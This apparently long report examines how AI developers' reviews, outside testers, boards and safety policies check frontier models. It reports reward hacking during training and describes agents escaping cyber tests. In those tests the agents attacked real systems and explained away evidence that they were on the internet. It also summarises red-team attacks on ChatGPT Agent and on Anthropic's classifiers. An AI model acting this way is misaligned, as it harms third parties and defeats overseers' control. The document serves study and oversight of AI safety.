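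So far, internal reviews have mostly changed plans and written rules. Researchers at Stanford say they altered their designs, OpenAI tightened its launch rules after its review failed, and Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review. Reviews seem most likely to change what a team does when they begin early and withhold something the team needs. Public evidence that a review has delayed a frontier model against the wishes of those launching it is scarce, although companies may not publicise such cases. A failing review can seem to work from outside, because every form is complete and every product has approval. The problems appear in the files, where reviews begin days before launch, objections go unanswered, and products leave review unchanged.

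## Red teams, outside testers and dedicated safety teams

The most useful evidence for reviewers of a model often comes from people who have tried to make it fail. These testers work for developers, governments or independent organisations. Few of them can fix the problems they find, so their effect on safety depends on how the developer responds.

### From a finding to a repair

Testers need access to the system and enough time to understand it. When they find a fault, they need to report it to someone who is required to respond, and engineers need to fix it. The testers should then attack the system again, because a fix may stop one attack but not a slight variation on it.

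In July 2025 a US government team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more work, the team combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, creating an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If the testers had run out of time after their first analysis, they would probably have reported the flaws as harmless.

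The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked for longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, versions of models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. The institute would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would retest it. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI says the institute considers the safeguards substantially stronger as a result.

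Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for attempts to misuse a model. Testers found that a false claim of human review could get harmful material past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched this. Another attack exposed a broader weakness, so Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. The account gives no repair times, so readers cannot compare Anthropic's speed with OpenAI's.

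Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025, and they chose which findings to describe. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said the work had produced concrete security improvements, but it cited the companies' own posts. Its endorsement is still some evidence, since its testers knew what they had found. Neither company mentions a finding it declined to fix or a launch it delayed because of a finding. The testers couldn't have insisted on a fix or a delay, because the companies had signed the agreements voluntarily. When the agreements began in 2024, NIST described the US institute's role as giving feedback on possible improvements.

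### Testing time

Other testers have reportedly had much less time. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that it hadn't cut corners in its one-week testing of GPT-4o, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months previously. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

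Automation can speed up a fixed set of tests. It may help less when testers have to rethink their first conclusion, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, although CAISI used the agent itself to help find the flaws.

The newspaper reports and the companies' accounts of their work with governments can both be true, because they describe different testing. The newspapers described tests before particular releases, while UK AISI tested safeguards for months, across two launches. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests before a launch. That may be right, but when a collaboration isn't tied to a launch, nobody has an obvious moment to stop a launch.

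Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Publishing the number of working days spent on testing would at least make the timing visible. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* already recommends that assessments disclose the system tested, the methods and the resources available, and this number would be easy to add.

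### Patches and delays

A developer can patch a safeguard while a product stays on sale, so testers should find it much easier to get a patch than a delay. The public record fits this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several findings that interrupted the company's work, and all but one came from its own staff or monitoring.

| Finding | Who found it | Response |
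|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | OpenAI repaired them within one business day |
| An attack that evaded Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Government testers | Anthropic redesigned the safeguards |
| A model in training was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly, February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic discarded three days of training |
| Faulty training tasks were outpacing the checks on them, spring 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month |
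| Models had entered real systems during security tests, summer 2026 | Anthropic and UK AISI | Anthropic paused security tests, and paused riskier training for several weeks |

During the month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal would also help, because someone could later check whether the reasons were good.

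Anthropic doesn't say whether these interruptions made any model reach customers later. The closest public example of a release delayed by safety findings is probably Anthropic's Mythos. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as a significant leap. Anthropic's chief executive lists the delay among the company's most expensive decisions for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the decisions on that list were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them.

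### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has gone beyond testing and examined Anthropic's whole argument that its models are safe. Anthropic makes this argument in the periodic risk reports that its safety policy requires.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence that the model couldn't do such research, including results from METR's own tests.

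METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. METR had done much the same with an earlier report on sabotage, which Anthropic revised between 11 February and 3 March. Opus 4.6 was already on the market by the time of the May review, so the review couldn't have affected the decision to release it, though better reports are still useful.

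The next review covered misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

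METR's best guess in October was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

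METR saw much more for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

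Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's review may have contributed, but Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

Access has improved since the first reviews. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, with no company veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access, joining Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's work has also affected practice at OpenAI, which widened its internal monitoring in 2026 after an outside test found the weaknesses described in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds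 Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this makes METR a real check. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, it shares a research centre with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The reviews suggest that these ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority is harder to answer, because a bank has no such power over its government supervisor.

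More independence wouldn't solve every problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. For now, even an expert with full access may have to rely on judgement, and readers can check that judgement only if the company lets the expert publish the evidence.

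### When the test does the damage

In security tests, testers often have a model try to break into a simulated computer network. They usually turn off some of the normal safeguards to measure what the model can do. If the simulation is connected to the internet, the model may attack a real target.

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape from a test in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered real systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left it available. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had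 noticed the intrusion.

The search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The outside investigation therefore led to an important finding before METR had received the transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it said the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

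Government testers had a similar problem. In 9 of UK AISI's 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is.

Anthropic now asks outside partners to run security tests without internet access by default, check the isolation beforehand, tell the model exactly what is off limits, and monitor each run so they can stop it. It resumed these tests only with those practices in place. The practices will probably make testing slower and somewhat less realistic, so developers should allow more time for it.

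Anthropic has at least checked whether its newer models do better, using a simulated version of one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. That rate is still high, and Anthropic doubts how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

### The standing of safety teams

Testers who work inside a developer can start earlier and see more than outsiders, but they depend on the company for computing power and for their team's existence. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised that 20% of the computing power it had already secured would go to the problem over four years.

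The promise covered only the computing power the company had so far, so the promised share of the total would shrink as the company grew. If a company had 100 units when it made such a promise and 800 units three years later, the 20 promised units would be only 2.5% of the total. Even so, *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said on resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

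Zhu recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team that month and told Bloomberg it was integrating the group's work more closely into its other research. BTW Media's *OpenAI improves AI safety through U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI later restated the promise as 20% of its computing resources for safety research. That wording makes the promise harder to check, because a company can count many kinds of work as safety research.

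Other companies have broken up similar teams and given similar reasons. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, but kept a separate office for responsible AI and said it was still investing in that work. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year, moved most of the staff to generative AI, and said it would continue to prioritise safety.

These explanations may be partly right. Safety researchers who work alongside product engineers may hear about problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. But they may end up doing ordinary product work, especially if their new manager's main goal is a launch. Outsiders could judge a reorganisation better if the company published how many people still worked mainly on safety a year later, how much computing power they had used, and who could reassign them.

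A company can also assign many more people to a safety problem without creating a permanent team. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This seems a sensible way to clear a backlog of known problems, but it is less suited to open-ended research like Superalignment's, where nobody can predict when the work will be finished.

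Testers have clearly got developers to repair safeguards, correct risk reports and make the tests safer. They have been most effective when they had deep access and regular contact with the engineers who make the repairs, and when their findings didn't threaten a launch date. Developers have mostly interrupted training because of problems they found themselves, and there is little public evidence of an outside tester delaying a release. When testing fails, the system card may still list many testers, even though they received the model days before launch and nobody asked them to test the repairs. A failing safety team may keep its name and its place on the company's website while the company leaves its requests for computing power unanswered.

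## Boards, charters and ownership

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, whereas testers and reviewers can usually only advise one. A company's charter, its founding legal document, largely determines who sits on the board and whose interests they must serve. Some founders of AI companies have written unusual charters, hoping that someone will still have the legal authority to refuse a launch when billions of dollars depend on it.

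### What a charter can change

Directors of an ordinary American company answer to shareholders, who mostly want the company to become more valuable. A charter can give directors a different duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, states that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

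That duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Anthropic has acknowledged that public benefit status alone doesn't make directors accountable to the public.

A charter can also change who appoints the directors. This probably matters more, because directors have good reason to listen to whoever can remove them. A charter can also give directors a veto over particular decisions, such as releasing a model, and a right to information about the company's work. The right to information is easy to overlook, but directors can't veto a launch they only hear about afterwards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

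A board has power over the company, but it can't force engineers to stay, investors to fund the next model or a cloud supplier to keep offering good terms. Before using its authority, it has to consider how much of the company could be lost within a week.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business. The board's duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

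On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, and several senior researchers followed.

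On Saturday the chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to the company's safety practices. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at his company.

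By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, but Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the employee revolt and huge pressure from investors.

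### Whether the structure failed or the board misused it

One reading is that the structure failed, because the directors had the legal authority they needed but people without a vote made their decision unworkable. Employees also had money at stake, since the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Another board with better reasons would have faced the same pressures.

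The other reading is that the board used a workable structure badly. It hadn't found a successor staff would accept, prepared Microsoft for the news or explained its decision. The directors did have specific complaints, some of which came out in 2026, when Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, took the company to trial over its departure from its nonprofit origins. The jury ruled against him, but former directors testified that Altman had misled them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

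Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, a governance expert testified that a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened. OpenAI's directors might have kept more staff on their side by describing an incident like this, though they may have had legal reasons to stay silent.

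A better explanation might not have been enough by Monday, though. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to stop the company from falling apart, so someone could want him back without thinking the board was wrong about him. Microsoft's offer also made it much easier for staff to leave together, and the board had nothing comparable to offer those who stayed.

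Both readings seem partly right. The board's silence lost it support it might have kept, but the structure gave it little room for error. This board never tried to stop a dangerous model, so neither reading shows that a board can't. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. Employees and investors would have found a one-month delay to one model much easier to accept than the loss of their chief executive, so the same board might well have persuaded them to accept it.

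There are few other cases to learn from. Fortune counts only three for-profit companies that have appointed guardians of their mission with power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where it says the arrangement ended in "spectacular failure". Its article describes a paper on such companies, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School.

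### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had bargaining power because OpenAI needed them not to object. They secured 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring.

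OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have created a typical public benefit corporation and a separate nonprofit for philanthropy. Not For Private Gain notes that the nonprofit's work would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. Under the plan that took effect in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

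The most important safety conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| Condition | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | OpenAI hasn't said which decisions it counts as safety and security |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds | The committee's chair has testified to two formal requests for delay |
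| The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get | Zico Kolter has the role, but outsiders don't know what the company has told him |
| Within a year, a second director must serve only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote |
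| The company must provide staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs | As of September 2026, there was no public sign of staff assigned to oversight |

The committee can halt a release, while OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group only advises. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that the company hadn't pushed back.

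This testimony is probably the best public evidence that a body above management has delayed a frontier developer's release. It also weakens the objection of Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But the testimony came from the committee's chair, and Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respected the committee's authority, or that the delays were short and did the business little harm.

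The restructuring may not have caused the delays either. The nonprofit's board had set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and California's conditions largely preserved it. Without dates for the delays, we can't tell whether they came before or after the restructuring in October 2025.

A veto over releases also does little about harm that happens before a release. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the important decisions were about whether to keep testing. Not For Private Gain recounts that staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server, the company resumed its cyberattack tests. It isn't publicly known whether the committee, whose members are part-time directors, heard about any of this in time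 to step in.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

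Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust has five seats for trustees, who hold no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The lawyers who helped design it explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time.

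Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its October filing set out five classes of shares, which Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Most shareholder matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total |
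| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | The same matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

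The founders' share doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and they could give away 98% of it without losing control of the vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

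Shareholders, including the founders, therefore can't simply vote out the trust's four directors. Those directors can outvote the other three, but only while the trust keeps its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, points out that one of the four resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. If the remaining six directors had split evenly over a release, the chief executive would usually have had the deciding vote.

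Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which may be a more serious weakness. Anthropic's employees could apparently help defeat the trust by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's employees did to defeat their board. This power might protect the company from reckless or incompetent trustees, but it would also weaken the trust when it is most needed, which is when the founders and most of the staff want to go ahead with something dangerous.

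Outsiders have had trouble judging the trust because many of its rules were secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the unpublished agreement might leave it without real power. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions but that its terms were still undisclosed.

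### Whether the trust has changed a safety decision

Anthropic (2026) calls the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trust's best-documented actions are appointments. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, two directors it elected, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust could therefore influence a release through these directors, but there is no public record of the committee delaying a model.

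Nothing public connects the trust to Anthropic's own delays. Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026), and in November 2026 he announced a delay in training. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the filing for executives to defer to the board on such questions. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trust's right of approval also covers only releases that the company justifies largely by pointing to its rivals.

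The trust may still have had an effect. Executives might drop a risky plan because they expect its directors to object, and nobody outside the company would find out. Or the trustees may have had nothing to overrule, because the founders who created the trust share many of their concerns. The trust may matter most after the founders leave, or if competition changes their minds.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be well placed to notice executives hiding something or ignoring their duties. Judging whether an ambiguous test result justifies a delay is harder, and for that they would probably need technical staff who don't report to the chief executive.

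### Founder control and public benefit status

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. A founder with that much power can hold back a model even if investors object, but can also release one against the advice of everyone else in the company. Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves to use their 50.1%, and the trust still chooses most of the directors.

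Founder control has become common in technology. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This suggests investors haven't suffered, although the most promising companies may be the ones that can demand such terms. These returns don't show whether founders use their freedom to make products safer.

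There also seems to be no good study of whether public benefit corporations delay or withhold dangerous products more often than ordinary companies do. Such a study would face the same problems of self-selection and small numbers as other comparisons of frontier developers.

Public benefit status can be temporary, too. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. Fan and Nguyen trace the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to concerns about AI safety. They want corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Such a law would stop a company from quietly abolishing its committee, but it would also have to guarantee that the committee gets information and staff.

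### Evidence that would settle the question

To show that a governance structure changed a release decision, a researcher would need records from before the decision of the planned launch date, what executives recommended, and what the directors or trustees knew and asked for. The structure made a difference if executives were ready to launch and the model came out later, or with stronger safeguards, because someone used a power that an ordinary board lacks. If executives had already decided to wait, the directors or trustees only confirmed that decision.

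Kolter's two requests would be the best place to start. OpenAI could publish the dates, the length of each delay and what testers did with the extra time, while leaving out details that might help an attacker. It already has to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, so it wouldn't need a new process. Similarly, Anthropic's trust could report how often its directors voted against management on safety.

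So far, boards and their committees have briefly removed a chief executive and, on Kolter's account, delayed several OpenAI models. They seem most likely to succeed when they hear about a problem before launch and ask for something that staff and investors can accept. A failing structure may keep all its formal powers while reserved seats stay empty, part-time directors have nobody to verify what executives tell them, and the committee learns of an incident only after it is over.

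## Published safety policies and the laws that now require them

Directors who are considering halting a release need a standard to judge it by, preferably one the company wrote before anyone knew which release was at stake. A safety framework can provide this. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union now have rules built around these frameworks. But companies still write their own frameworks and can change them, so a framework's value depends heavily on whether the company keeps its commitments when doing so becomes difficult.

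### How an if-then commitment works

Each if-then commitment in Anthropic's original policy had four parts: a threshold for a dangerous capability, a test of whether a new model had reached it, the safeguards the company needed if the model had, and a pause if those safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is mainly about chemical and biological weapons. It combines stronger protection for the model weights with classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would require.

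Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In October 2024, version 2.0 let the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve interim measures instead, provided these gave the same level of assurance. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found no mention of this change in the company's own account of the revision.

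The policy also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which is fairly ordinary in a competitive industry.

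### Anthropic's own assessment

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, it also published an assessment of the policy's first two and a half years. Anthropic had hoped the policy would force the company to build safeguards, encourage rivals to copy it, and create agreement about when AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act.

The first hope has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic developed more accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and in May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models as a precaution, without being sure that they had passed the threshold. The policy had specified the standard before Anthropic met it, which makes it more plausible that the policy influenced the company than if Anthropic had written the standard to fit what it already had. Still, Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, since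 some rivals have similar ones.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also copied at least the form of Anthropic's policy, adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The British government influenced them too, by setting out in 2023 what such frameworks should contain.

The hoped-for agreement mostly didn't emerge. Anthropic found that its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them. By 2026 they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company will struggle to persuade governments and rivals to act when it is unsure whether its own model is dangerous.

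### Why version 3.0 dropped the pause

Version 3.0 changed all four parts of the commitment.

| Part | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Safeguards specified for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards specified for the next level only |
| Test | A full assessment after a large jump in capability or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
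| Safeguard | Stronger levels required as models improve | ASL-3 protections stay; many stronger measures become recommendations to the whole industry |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause; a promise to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly ahead |

Anthropic argues for dropping the pause because, if it stopped alone, others would carry on and less careful companies might take the lead. It also argues that it would lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is plausible, but it assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it, and a company is a poor judge of that. The argument also depends on how long the pause lasts, since stopping for a few weeks would reduce its lead much less than stopping for a year.

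The argument's next premise is that the thresholds were too ambiguous. A vague threshold matters more when crossing it is burdensome, because staff then have a reason to decide that a model hasn't crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, ambiguity alone doesn't justify dropping a promise, because a company that is unsure can act as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

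That was manageable for ASL-3, but the argument's remaining premise is that the higher safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to protect model weights from the most capable national intelligence services and thinks doing so will probably require help from governments. A promise to pause until such security exists could therefore mean stopping for years. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

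The argument depends on the premise that the world would be less safe if Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't. Without that premise, ambiguous tests and impossible safeguards would only be reasons for a longer pause. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release would say that the promise was meant to make Anthropic pause in such cases.

### Objections and a mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the governance research organisation GovAI, were initially rather negative about version 3.0 because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking a pause commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk but justifies going ahead will cause much less trouble. An actual pause would also have given everyone else a credible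 warning.

They also worried that people may now trust Anthropic's new promises less, because many had understood the earlier one as binding and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Rivals that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might weaken theirs too, without adding anything in return. They argued that if the underlying problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation that slows everyone.

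They became more positive on closer study. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third option because using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk its model added. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective measures at comparable cost.

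The new policy also added two kinds of document. Risk Reports assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain its decisions to go ahead. METR's reviews of these reports have already led to corrections. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but doesn't promise to meet. Williams and Freund thought both kinds of document were valuable, though they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggested that Anthropic could easily have promised minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals.

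Their preference for honesty over a promise the company won't keep is reasonable, but it implies that the strongest safety promise in the industry probably wouldn't have worked when needed. Gallagher recounts that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, arguing that investors and computing suppliers wouldn't tolerate promises that seriously reduced returns.

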